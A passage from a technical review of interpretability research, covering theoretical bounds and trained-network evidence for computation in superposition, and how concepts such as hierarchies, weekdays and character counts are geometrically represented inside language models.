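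A large part of this requirement comes from fixing the order of the outputs. If the network can output the right set of ANDs in any order, the requirement in the example falls to about 10,400 bits, or 37 neurons.

Adler and Shavit also allow for networks that make mistakes, but they test only inputs that activate one of the listed pairs. Only 1,000 of the 499,500 pairs are on the list, so a network that always outputs zero would be correct on 99.8% of all inputs with two active features. The Ω(m′ log m′) bound holds as long as the network's error rate on the tested inputs is below one half by some fixed margin. The proof uses lists that differ on many test inputs, so that a receiver can still identify the intended list despite the errors, as with an error-correcting code.

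A network can store exponentially more features than it can compute. O(log m′) neurons can store m′ features if the number of active ones is fixed, and 4,096 neurons have room for the 6 × 10¹⁷ nearly perpendicular directions counted earlier. But a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 8-bit weights holds only about 134 million bits. By the counting argument, that limits an arbitrary list of ANDs to about 3 million entries when there are also about 3 million features.

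Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a better guide than the number of neurons to how many features a network can compute, and that pruning or distilling a model must eventually remove some abilities. Shi and colleagues caution that the second conclusion depends on showing that the model's task fits the assumptions. The bound applies to a design that must be able to compute every list, whereas a single trained model has to compute only one function, which may have a much shorter description.

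### A construction that nearly matches the bound

Adler and Shavit also show how to build a network that computes any list of m′ ANDs exactly with O(√m′ log m′) neurons, which is within a factor of about √(log m′) of the lower bound. The network's inputs, neurons and outputs are all in superposition, and the construction assumes that at most two features are active at once.

The simplest case is a list in which each feature appears only once. The network gives every AND its own random set of neurons, called an output channel, and proceeds as follows:

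1. It estimates the stored features and sends the two inputs of each AND into that AND's channel.
2. With a bias of −1, the neurons in the channel stay on only if both inputs are active.
3. It averages over each channel to recover the answers, and writes them into a fresh random code.
4. It pushes values close to 0 to exactly 0 and values close to 1 to exactly 1.

The last step lets the next layer start without error, so such networks can be chained to any depth. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) describe the underlying principle in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*. When features outnumber neurons, no linear readout can reproduce all their values exactly, but if the features are sparse, comparing each reading with a threshold can still give the right answer every time.

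A feature that appears in many ANDs is a problem because it half-activates many overlapping channels at once. Adler and Shavit call a feature light if it appears in at most m′^(1/4) of the m′ ANDs and heavy otherwise. With 1,000 ANDs, the cutoff is 5.6. If a thousand features share the 2,000 input places, each appears twice on average, and nearly all are light. The network uses output channels for ANDs of two light features. For ANDs of two heavy features, it uses the method from the universal AND, which gives each input a random code shared by all its ANDs. This is feasible because there can be only about 2m′^(3/4) heavy features. ANDs of one light and one heavy feature must be split into further cases and need a special gate that detects when two heavy features are active.

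The near-match holds only for very sparse features. With k active features, the width of this construction grows by a further factor of O(k2^k log m), compared with k² for the error-corrected circuits of Hänni and colleagues. For a million outputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two widths are 1,000 × k2^k and 10,000 × k². Using a separate neuron for each AND would take a million neurons, a width that the first construction passes at eight active features and the second reaches at ten. These constructions prove that computation in superposition is possible, but they give no useful guarantee when about 300 features are active, which is roughly the number of active dictionary entries per token in Claude 3 Sonnet.

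### Why the universal AND escapes the bound

The universal AND seems to break the lower bound. It has one output for each pair of features, so 1,000 features give m′ = 499,500 outputs. The bound requires the width to grow at least as fast as √(m′ log m′), which is faster than the number of features m, but the construction's width grows only as a power of log m.

The universal AND does not contradict the lower bound, which counts the information needed to choose one list of pairs from an enormous class of lists. The universal AND is a single fixed circuit that computes every pair, so there is only one possible list, and choosing it requires no information.

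Someone using the outputs has to choose which ANDs to read. Suppose a researcher wants 1,000 particular ANDs from a universal-AND layer for 1,000 features. Each AND needs its own readout, and specifying one pair out of 499,500 takes about 19 bits. Specifying all 1,000 takes about 18,900 bits, the same amount as in the counting argument. Hänni and colleagues don't count the readouts as part of the network, so this information takes up none of its neurons. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) describes the readout in this task as a stand-in for a later probe, or for further layers that need a large share of the ANDs.

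If the outputs must also be in superposition, the network has to select the 1,000 ANDs itself. It must produce a vector of d numbers that contains those ANDs and little else, and it can record the choice only in tables with d rows and d columns. If each AND had a separate output neuron, the last table would have 1,000 rows and could hold all the necessary bits even if d were small. The lower bound on bits would still apply, but it would no longer imply a wide layer.

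Any reading with an error below 1/2 becomes exact once it is compared with 1/2, so, as Shi and colleagues show, the difference can't be explained by one construction being approximate and the other exact. The deep circuits of Hänni and colleagues, by contrast, must compute particular gates and pass the results on in superposition. They stay within the bound because d^1.5 grows more slowly than d²/log d.

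### How the threshold and the error criterion change capacity

These results give growth rates but do not determine the constants. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li and colleagues find the constants for a simpler setting, in which the feature directions and the set of k active features are again random. For every pair of features, a separate unit adds their two readings and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold θ. The only resource counted is the width of the stored vector, not the number of units.

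Without interference, the sum would be 0, 1 or 2, and the natural threshold is 3/2. Li and colleagues compare it with the best possible threshold under two definitions of success. One requires the expected number of wrong outputs to go to zero. The other requires the probability that every output is correct to go to one. The table gives the width at which each becomes possible, as a multiple of k ln m, when m is so much larger than k that ln k is negligible beside ln m:

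| Requirement | θ = 3/2 | Best θ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors goes to 0 | 16 | 4 |
| All outputs correct with probability going to 1 | 8 | 2 |

These constants matter a lot because the number of features that fit grows exponentially with the width. At a fixed width, reducing the constant from 8 to 2 raises the number of features to its fourth power.

The best threshold is higher than 3/2 because false positives are more likely than false negatives at that threshold. A false positive usually comes from a pair with one active feature, whose sum should be 1, when the inactive feature has an unusually high reading. There are m − k inactive features, so some of their readings will be very high. A false negative requires low readings from two active features, and there are only k of those. When m is much larger than k, the threshold should therefore be close to 2, which raises the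 margin against false positives from 1/2 to nearly 1. Since the noise shrinks as 1/√d, doubling the margin reduces the required width by a factor of four.

A small change in the threshold can be enough to make all the outputs correct in most trials. Li and colleagues simulated 1,024 active features out of about a trillion, at a width of roughly 370,000. All the outputs were correct in 2 of 4,096 trials with a threshold of 3/2, and in 3,984 with a threshold of about 1.60.

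The two definitions of success differ because errors come in clusters. All the pairs that contain a given active feature use the same reading of it, so a very high reading produces false positives with many partners at once. This is rare, but it causes so many errors that it dominates the average. In an extreme simulation with 1,024⁶⁴ features, every output was correct in all 4,096 trials, although the expected number of errors per trial was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. If a network has to be right nearly all the time, keeping the expected number of errors low can make it up to twice as wide as necessary. The expected number is the relevant measure if a rare failure that affects very many outputs would be unacceptable.

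Neither choice matters much when m is only moderately larger than k. In the limit where ln m and ln k grow at the same rate, all four thresholds become 32k ln k.

Reading each feature separately before computing the ANDs takes less width than reading the ANDs directly. With m = k⁴, identifying the active features requires a width of 18k ln k, while reading the ANDs with the best threshold requires 50k ln k. But a network that reads the features first needs a unit for every feature before it can compute any ANDs. A later layer also has to store the results, and k active features produce k(k − 1)/2 active ANDs, which is 45 for ten features and 4,950 for a hundred.

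All these figures assume that the active features are a random set. If someone who knows the directions can choose the worst set, the width must grow as k² ln m, the same quadratic growth in k that Garg and colleagues found for linear readout. These figures also assume that the stored vector is a sum of feature directions. Li and colleagues show that a non-linear code needs only 2k numbers, however many features there are. If features 2 and 5 are active, one can store the coefficients of the polynomial (y − 2)²(y − 5)². It is zero at 2 and 5 and at least 1 at every other whole number, so the sum of its values at any two features is zero only if both are active. That sum is a linear function of the coefficients, so one threshold unit can test it. However, this code requires high precision. For two active features numbered near a million, the largest coefficient is about 10²⁴, and the unit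 must still distinguish 0 from 1.

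## Do trained networks compute in superposition?

Mathematicians chose the weights in all these constructions by hand. Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce a loss. Shi and colleagues conclude that the constructions do not guarantee that training finds such weights. Researchers have therefore trained small networks on tasks with more functions than neurons and examined the results.

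### A hundred functions with fifty neurons

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, used a small network to test a method that splits a network's weights into components. The network has 100 input features, most of them zero on any one input and the rest between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix turns them into a vector of 1,000 numbers. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons takes this vector as input, and a residual connection adds the unchanged vector to the layer's output. The transpose of the matrix then converts the sum into 100 outputs. Output i should equal xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), where xᵢ is input feature i. The residual connection supplies the xᵢ, so the neurons apparently have to compute only the 100 ReLUs.

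The naive solution gives 50 features a neuron each and leaves out the other 50. Leaving out a feature adds an average squared error of 1/6 when the feature is active, so the average over all features is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network had a lower loss, as if it were computing 100 functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation". They avoided the term "computation in superposition" because they suspected that their network depended less on sparsity, but they couldn't settle the question.

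Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The 100 random directions are not exactly perpendicular, so this path returns each feature plus a little of the others. If W is the matrix whose columns are the directions, the path outputs WᵀWx instead of x. The neurons have to make up the difference, and their real target is

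y = ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − WᵀW.

The entries of M off the diagonal are typically about 1/√1000, or 0.03, in size. They look like noise that should make the task harder, but a case with two features and one neuron shows how they can make it easier. Suppose only one feature is active at a time, and add m times each feature to the other's label. Let the neuron compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and send (1 + m)/2 times the result to both outputs. The average loss is

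(1/6) · [(1 − m)²/2 + m²].

The loss is 0.0833 at m = 0, the same as for the naive solution. It falls to 0.0556 at m = 1/3 and returns to 0.0833 at m = 2/3. The neuron can't distinguish the two features at any value of m. The loss falls because mixing makes their labels more alike.

Bhagat and colleagues found a similar pattern with 100 features. With M = 0, the trained network did no better than the naive solution on sparse inputs. A network trained with mixing lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it without mixing. Replacing M with a random matrix restored the advantage, which grew as the size of the matrix's entries increased to about 0.03 and shrank beyond that. The neurons also read from and wrote to mostly the 50 directions associated with the largest eigenvalues of M.

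The full mechanism remains unknown. Bhagat and colleagues built weights from M alone that beat the naive loss and reproduced the shape of the curve, but these weights had a higher loss than the trained ones and were less sparse. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single runs without error bars. Still, the low loss is no longer evidence that 50 neurons computed 100 ReLUs.

### Why the choice of loss matters

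Without mixing, training on squared error could hardly have beaten the naive solution. Suppose exactly one feature is active and its value is positive. The simplified network has no biases, so doubling the input doubles every output. On such inputs, a 100 × 100 table of how strongly each feature drives each output therefore describes the network completely. Ideally, the table would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. But everything passes through 50 neurons, so the table's rank is at most 50, and any such table has a total squared error of at least 50, which is exactly the naive solution's error.

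In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Under squared error, their network handled only half of the 100 features. Under the fourth power, it handled all of them about equally well, as did networks trained with other exponents from 2.5 to 8. Heimersheim had also worked on both earlier studies.

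Each feature has a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 features. The input weights are about 0.34 on a feature's own neurons and −0.02 on the others. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the values one feature produced on its neurons and placed them on another feature's neurons, the second feature had the strongest output in every pair they tested. They also rebuilt the network from its codes and three numbers: one weight for neurons in the code, one for the rest, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network had 1.13 times the trained network's loss, compared with 28 times for the naive solution.

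This is good evidence of computation in superposition, and the codes resemble the random subsets in the universal AND of Hänni and colleagues. But the outputs reach only about 81% of their correct values, and each active feature also disturbs the other 99 outputs. The per-feature errors that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plot cover only inputs on which the feature is positive, so they leave out most of this interference. The rank argument shows how large it must be. The table compares the naive solution with the best that 50 neurons could do at an 81% response, when a single feature has the value 1:

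| Solution | Sum of squared errors | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, averaged over all features | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shared codes, interference spread evenly | 0.69 | 0.006 |

On these inputs, sharing neurons increases the squared error by at least 38%. It replaces a few large errors with many small ones of about 0.08, which become negligible when raised to the fourth power. The fourth-power error is therefore closer than the squared error to the theory's usual criterion, ε-linear representation, which limits the largest error.

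Language models instead train on a loss that depends on the probability they give to the correct next token. *Neural networks learn bloom filters* (Gibson, 2026) used a loss of this kind. The network receives a few tokens from a vocabulary much larger than its width, and has to give those tokens equal probabilities and all others zero. Training again produced sparse binary codes.

Gibson compares the result to a Bloom filter, which stores a set by marking a few random positions for each member. An item counts as a member if all its positions are marked, so the filter never misses a member but sometimes accepts a non-member. In rare cases, the network made the same kind of mistake, giving substantial probability to an extra token when the other tokens' codes happened to cover that token's code. Gibson does not fully explain the mechanism and says there is no evidence that language models use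 it.

### Channels in networks that learn logical formulas

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), Adler, Alistarh and Shavit searched trained networks for the output channels of Adler and Shavit's construction, in which the inputs of each AND share a set of neurons. Their first network had 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. It learned from 30,000 examples to compute whether at least one of eight ANDs was true. Each input belonged to exactly one AND.

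Adler and colleagues identified the channels from the weights alone. They separated the hidden neurons by the sign of their weight to the output. Among the neurons with a positive output weight, the two inputs of each AND had nearly identical patterns of weights. Inputs 3 and 11, for example, both had positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. These neurons also had negative biases, as expected if they compute ANDs. Adler and colleagues could also reconstruct the formula by ignoring the signs of the weights and pairing each input with the one whose weights correlated most strongly with its own. This almost always worked when the network was trained on enough data.

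A network with 16 neurons doesn't need superposition to compute eight ANDs, so Adler and colleagues also trained networks with 32 inputs, 16 to 64 hidden neurons and up to 64 ANDs of four inputs each. They counted a neuron as part of an AND's channel if its weights from the AND's four inputs and its weight to the AND's output were all positive. Such neurons were more common in the trained networks than in random weights with the same share of positive entries. But errors began to accumulate once there were about as many ANDs as neurons.

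The number of available weights explains why. With 32 neurons, about 16 have positive output weights, and each of these has about 16 positive input weights, or about 256 in total. Each channel neuron uses four of these weights for one AND, so 32 ANDs can have only about two channel neurons each. The trained networks reached this limit and started to fail below roughly two neurons per AND.

Adler and colleagues acknowledge that these networks do not really achieve superposition. Adler and Shavit now cite the experiments as showing that their technique emerges naturally in training. The experiments show channels, but they do not show networks computing more features than they have neurons.

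One further experiment comes closer to showing computation in superposition. A network with 128 inputs and 128 hidden neurons learned to detect four consecutive ones, which can start at 125 positions. Seventy neurons formed the channels, with about 13 for each position. A simple rule applied to these 70 neurons alone found the exact set of starting positions on 83% of test inputs, although the network was trained only to answer yes or no. However, the whole network had more neurons than positions, and neighbouring positions share three of their four inputs.

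### More functions than neurons, without a special code

The networks in *Compressed Computation* do produce more functions than they have neurons. Newgas trained them on the universal AND, typically with 100 inputs, three of them active, and 1,000 neurons for 4,950 ANDs. Every neuron contributes to every AND, unlike in the sparse hand-built solution. Each input weight takes one of two values, for example 0.1 or −0.25, apparently at random.

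To read one AND, the output layer divides the neurons into four classes according to their weights on the two inputs. With a bias of 0.05 and no interference, the classes give these values:

| Active inputs | Both weights high | High on first only | High on second only | Both low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
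| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two middle ones and multiplying by four gives 1 in the last row and 0 in the others. Averaging over many neurons reduces the noise from other active inputs.

Training the first layer matters less than this suggests. When Newgas froze it at random values and trained only the readout, a similar pattern of readout weights appeared, and the two-valued weights improved the loss by only a constant factor. This agrees with Hänni and colleagues' theorem that random layers already make ANDs readable. The experiment shows that a trained readout can use a random layer, but it is weak evidence that training builds special mechanisms for computing in superposition. With ten or more active inputs, and especially with no more neurons than inputs, the networks often learned cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs and multiplying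 by 0.4.

A network can also recognise more facts than it has neurons without using superposition. *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* describes a six-neuron network that learned to recognise the names of eight athletes. Some neurons worked as a shared code, but others worked in pairs. Suppose "Babe" counts as 1, "Ruth" as −1, "Peyton" as 2 and "Manning" as −2. One neuron computes ReLU of the total and the other computes ReLU of minus the total. Both output zero for "Babe Ruth" and "Peyton Manning", but one outputs 1 for "Peyton Ruth". Two neurons can recognise any number of names this way, as long as no first name or surname appears in more than one full name. Their outputs are the same for every athlete, so later layers couldn't use them to look up the athlete's sport.

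### How trained codes compare with random ones

Borobia and colleagues measured how evenly networks share their neurons among features. A feature's leverage is roughly its share of the layer's dimensions, and the shares add up to the number of dimensions. For a layer of a given size, the average squared interference under the best linear readout is lowest when the shares are equal. They report the actual interference as a multiple of this minimum. With 100 features in 50 dimensions, the multiple is 1 if every feature has a share of 0.5, and 24.5 if half the features have shares of 0.98 and the rest have 0.02.

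Training 400 small networks gave ratios between 18.6 and 32.3 under squared error, but 1.0002 under the fourth power. This supports the finding that the loss determines whether features share neurons. But random codes scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005, so a ratio near 1 doesn't show that training found a clever arrangement.

Training does have some benefit on a second measure, the number of active features up to which some linear reading with a threshold is guaranteed to detect every feature. Under fourth-power error, this limit rose from 4.5 to 10.5 as the networks grew to a width of 400. Borobia and colleagues had predicted 10.8 before training the widest networks. Under squared error, the limit stayed at 1. But the advantage over untrained codes shrank from 42% to 18% over the same widths, so training might add little at the width of a language model.

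Borobia and colleagues also examined 40 released weight matrices: 24 dictionaries from sparse autoencoders and 16 output matrices from the MLPs of a language model. All had more interference than random codes of the same shape, with ratios from 1.006 to 1.202. For one small language model, they compared autoencoders trained on the model with others trained the same way on a randomly initialised copy. The ratio was lower for the random copy in all ten layers, so the unevenness reflects something the model had learned. These measurements show how features are arranged, but they do not show whether the model computes with them in superposition.

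### What would count as a test on a language model?

None of these experiments shows a language model computing in superposition. A convincing test could use one MLP layer and a list of people longer than the number of neurons in the layer. Their first names and surnames should recur in different combinations, which rules out the trick with two neurons. The layer would pass if:

1. Linear readouts with small errors identify each full name after the layer but not before it.
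2. These readouts are much more accurate than the best ones from the same layer with random weights.
3. Replacing one person's pattern of neuron activations with another's changes the model's later answers, such as which sport the person plays.
4. The overlaps between codes predict which names the model confuses.

The third condition checks that the model uses the information the readouts extract, and the fourth would distinguish shared codes from many separate mechanisms. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because a model may assemble a name over several layers, in which case no single layer would have to compute the whole list.

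## What shapes do concepts take inside language models?

The theory of superposition gives each feature a direction but doesn't define what it means for a concept such as "French" to have one. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three meanings in use: that the step from "man" to "woman" is parallel to the step from "king" to "queen", that a linear probe measures the concept, and that adding a fixed vector changes only that concept. They defined each precisely and proved that the three are connected.

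### Directions for words and for contexts

Their definitions concern the last step of a language model's computation. The model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x), and has a fixed vector γ(y) for every possible next word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), so a word is likely when its vector has a large inner product with the text's vector.

A concept is anything about the output that can change on its own. Male⇒female, for example, turns "king" into "queen" and the French "roi" into "reine". The concept has a direction γ̄ among the word vectors if γ(queen) − γ(king) and all other such differences are positive multiples of γ̄. The link to probes then takes one line:

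log [P(queen)/P(king)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(x)·γ̄,

where α is the multiple for this pair of words. The direction that connects the words is therefore also a linear probe for contexts.

Steering adds a direction λ̄ to a context vector. For example, λ̄ could be the difference between the context vectors for "She is the monarch of England" and "He is the monarch of England". Adding it should raise the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "roi" over "king". By the same formula, λ̄ must have a positive inner product with the word direction for male⇒female and an inner product of zero with the one for English⇒French. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently, as male⇒female and English⇒French can. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not causally separable.

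### The causal inner product

Each concept now has one direction among words and another among contexts. Training doesn't fix the angles between directions either, because the training objective depends only on the predictions, which can stay the same when the angles change. For example, suppose two word directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. A change of coordinates can turn them into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, and turn every context vector (a, b) into (a, b − a). Every inner product between a word and a context stays the same, and so does every prediction.

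Park and colleagues therefore look for an inner product under which all causally separable concepts are perpendicular, and call it a causal inner product. They prove that it also converts each concept's word direction into its context direction, provided there are enough separable concepts to span the space. To find one, they assume that learning whether a random word from the vocabulary is French reveals nothing about whether it is male or female. This leads to the formula

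⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. In effect, one stretches the space until the vocabulary is equally spread out in every direction, then measures angles as usual. The assumption leaves one free number per dimension. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and say that they have no principle for choosing.

They tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters. For each pair of words, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the omitted pair lined up with it. The pairs lined up much better than random pairs for every concept except thing⇒part. Most directions were nearly perpendicular to each other under the new inner product, apart from related ones such as different verb endings. The French⇒Spanish direction distinguished French from Spanish passages on Wikipedia, while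 male⇒female did not. Adding the male⇒female vector to the context "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word, and adding enough of it pushed "king" out of the top five.

### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite in the way that "king" has "queen". In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) represent a feature such as "is an animal" as a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. They prove that the vectors for the members of a category, such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish}, are the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three members, a tetrahedron for four, and so on in higher dimensions. The proof assumes that contexts can give the members any combination of probabilities. That assumption rules out, for example, three words whose vectors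 lie on one line, because the middle word's score would always fall between the other two and no context could make it the most likely.

Hierarchies of concepts produce right angles between vectors. Adding the "animal" vector should make animals more likely than plants without changing the odds of a bird over a mammal, so it must be perpendicular to the difference between the "bird" and "mammal" vectors. By a similar argument, the "mammal" vector equals the "animal" vector plus a perpendicular step, so a whole hierarchy consists of simplices joined at right angles.

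Park and colleagues estimated vectors for 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They report that the geometry of these vectors in Google's model Gemma agrees with the theorems. The final version of the study adds LLaMA-3.

A blog post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, reports that the same right angles appear practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't. Its longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, extends the objection to the simplices and the shapes built from them. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose four words have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the vector for a group is the average of its members:

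- The group of all four words has the vector (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).
- A subgroup of the first two has the vector (½, ½, 0, 0).
- The step from the group to the subgroup is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is perpendicular to the group's vector.

This is the predicted relation between "animal" and "mammal", but it holds for any group of words and any subgroup, as long as the word vectors are perpendicular and equally long. Unrelated words come close to meeting that condition in a space with thousands of dimensions, stretched so that the vocabulary is evenly spread. The simplices are even weaker evidence, because any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron. Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimate than an average, so the calculation doesn't prove that their right angles are an artefact, but the angles alone can't establish that the model represents a hierarchy. Stronger evidence would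 be a vector for mammals that also picks out mammals not used to estimate it.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They point out that the earlier study covers only the fixed word vectors in the last layer, and only concepts that fit in a single token, so it can't place Babe Ruth among baseball players. They studied the middle layers of four models across five domains: places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each domain and each level of the hierarchy, they learned a linear map from an item's vector to its parent's, and used it to derive vectors such as "part of Japan". They tested the maps on branches left out of training, for example by training on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa.

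In Llama 3.1 8B, the derived vectors identified the right parent for 52% of research topics and 93% of organisations, with the other domains in between. The test included only facts that the model had already got right in a quiz. Sakata and colleagues also edited activations, for example by subtracting "part of France" from the activation for Paris and adding "part of Germany". They counted this edit as a success if Germany became more likely than France. Edits like this worked 35% to 67% of the time, depending on the domain. In the larger Qwen3 14B, tested on a smaller set of examples, they worked for 55% of places but only 12% of organisms.

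The scores were highest when the maps used about 150 to 250 dimensions, out of the several thousand in each layer. A map trained on one domain could often be used to classify items in another, but seldom to steer the model's answers there. The model therefore seems to use a different subspace for each domain. Sakata and colleagues argue that the arrangement inside these subspaces is nevertheless similar. They used persistent homology, a method from topology that records how clusters and holes appear and disappear as one connects points at increasing distances. The average difference was 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and ordinary nouns. Some of the similarity between hierarchical domains may come from processing, because their vectors had passed through a learned map and an averaging step, while the nouns came straight from the model.

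### Concepts as sets of attributes

Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, objects that Park and colleagues define "animal" by listing its members and ignore what the members have in common. The alternative comes from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that starts from a table of objects and attributes. A concept is a set of objects together with all the attributes they share, such that no other object has all those attributes. Take three objects and two attributes:

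| | Has feathers | Can fly |
|---|---|---|
| Eagle | yes | yes |
| Penguin | yes | no |
| Bat | no | yes |

The concept "feathered" covers the eagle and the penguin, and the concept "flying" covers the eagle and the bat. Their intersection covers only the eagle, and the smallest concept that includes both covers all three animals. Concepts form a lattice when every pair has an intersection and a smallest concept that includes both.

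Xiong connects this to geometry by giving each attribute a direction and a threshold. An object has the attribute if its vector reaches the threshold along that direction, so all objects with the attribute lie on one side of a flat boundary. A concept with several attributes is the region where vectors meet all of their thresholds.

The main theorem is that the resulting concepts form a complete lattice. This holds for every table of objects and attributes, even one filled in at random, so the evidence about language models has to come from experiments. Xiong built five tables from WordNet, with attributes written by GPT-4o, and reports that model embeddings recover the tables and the hierarchy. The formulas for combining concepts appear to be reversed. Xiong takes the lower of the two concepts' scores on each attribute for an intersection and the higher for a union, but something in both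 "feathered" and "flying" should score high on both attributes.

### Days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that language models place the days of the week in order around one circle and the months around another. This puts Monday closer to Tuesday than to Thursday, which a simplex doesn't require. They searched for such shapes by grouping sparse-autoencoder entries with similar directions, then examining the part of each activation that a group reconstructs.

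A circle suits arithmetic that wraps around. If each day is one seventh of a turn after the previous one, "three days later" is a rotation by three sevenths of a turn, and the same matrix works for every starting day. If the days were positions 1 to 7 along a single direction, adding 3 to Saturday would give a position past 7, which matches no day.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gradually moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. This shows that activations between the two averages affect the output. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the whole circle, because a straight path between any two points might also produce smooth changes.

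### Counting characters along a curve

The most detailed evidence comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. In one prompt, lines are limited to 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42, which leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. The model receives only tokens, so it has to work out all these lengths.

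Gurnee and colleagues averaged an early layer's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, which they call a feature manifold, and six dimensions accounted for 95% of its variance. A linear probe can also read the count from this layer, with an R² of 0.985. A linear probe can read a position on a curve if some coordinate rises steadily along it, so the probe's success doesn't show that the count increases along a single direction.

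A curve that bends through a few dimensions lets the model represent 150 counts with vectors of about equal length, while keeping neighbouring counts far enough apart to be told apart despite noise. On a straight line, the same spacing would require very long vectors at one end. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions.

The bending causes ripples, which a simplified version with a closed loop can illustrate. Place each count at an angle θ and represent it by (cos θ, sin θ), an ordinary circle. Then add faster waves, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ and sin 3θ, and rescale the vector to length 1. The table shows how much two counts overlap, depending on how far apart they are on the loop:

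| Angle between counts | One wave, 2 dimensions | Three waves, 6 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | −0.33 |
| 135° | −0.71 | 0 |
| 180° | −1 | −0.33 |

With three waves, the overlap falls off much faster, so nearby counts are easier to tell apart. But the overlap also goes negative, recovers and goes negative again. Gurnee and colleagues saw this pattern in the model and showed that it results from compressing a sharp peak into a few dimensions.

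The waves also allow a single matrix to slide the entire curve along itself. To move every count forward by an angle a, the matrix rotates the first pair of coordinates by a, the second by 2a and the third by 3a. The model uses a similar operation to compare the count with the line width. An attention head multiplies the activations at the current token and at each earlier token by learned matrices, takes inner products, and copies information mostly from the positions where the inner products are highest. Line-break tokens store the width of the line that just ended, on a separate curve. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width.

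A single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but other heads use different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes all the values that matter. The model stores the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a random line break above a random non-break 91% of the time.

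Several interventions support this account:

- **Removing the curve.** Gurnee and colleagues deleted the subspace that contains the count. Predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break.
- **Changing the count.** At the end of the aluminum prompt, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another. Doing this within six dimensions, in three early layers and at the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model broke the line.
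- **Creating an illusion.** In records of changes to program code, the characters "@@" can mark a point from which to start counting. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted them into the prompt without changing the line's length, the counting heads attended to them and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. Most of the 180 other pairs of characters they tried had only a moderate effect.

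Changing the count is close to an interchange intervention, but it uses an average over many texts instead of a single source run. This experiment and the illusion, which Gurnee and colleagues predicted from what the heads do elsewhere, make their account one of the best-supported explanations of a mechanism in a commercial model. But it covers one task, and they could draw the curve only because they knew which quantity to look for. They also do not explain how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

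### Features as metric spaces

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between any two of them. This definition covers all these shapes. A feature that is either present or absent has a single value. The years of a century form an interval, the dates of the year form a circle, and a hierarchy forms a set of points with distances measured along a tree.

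The first hypothesis is that values and directions correspond one to one, and that the direction changes continuously with the value. If this holds and the set of values is closed and bounded, the feature and its image in activation space are topologically the same. For example, a circle of values must produce a closed loop, though the loop may be bent.

Their second hypothesis is that, for nearby values, the overlap between directions depends only on the distance d between the values. Write the overlap as g(d²), with g(0) = 1. Lengths in activation space then reveal distances in the feature:

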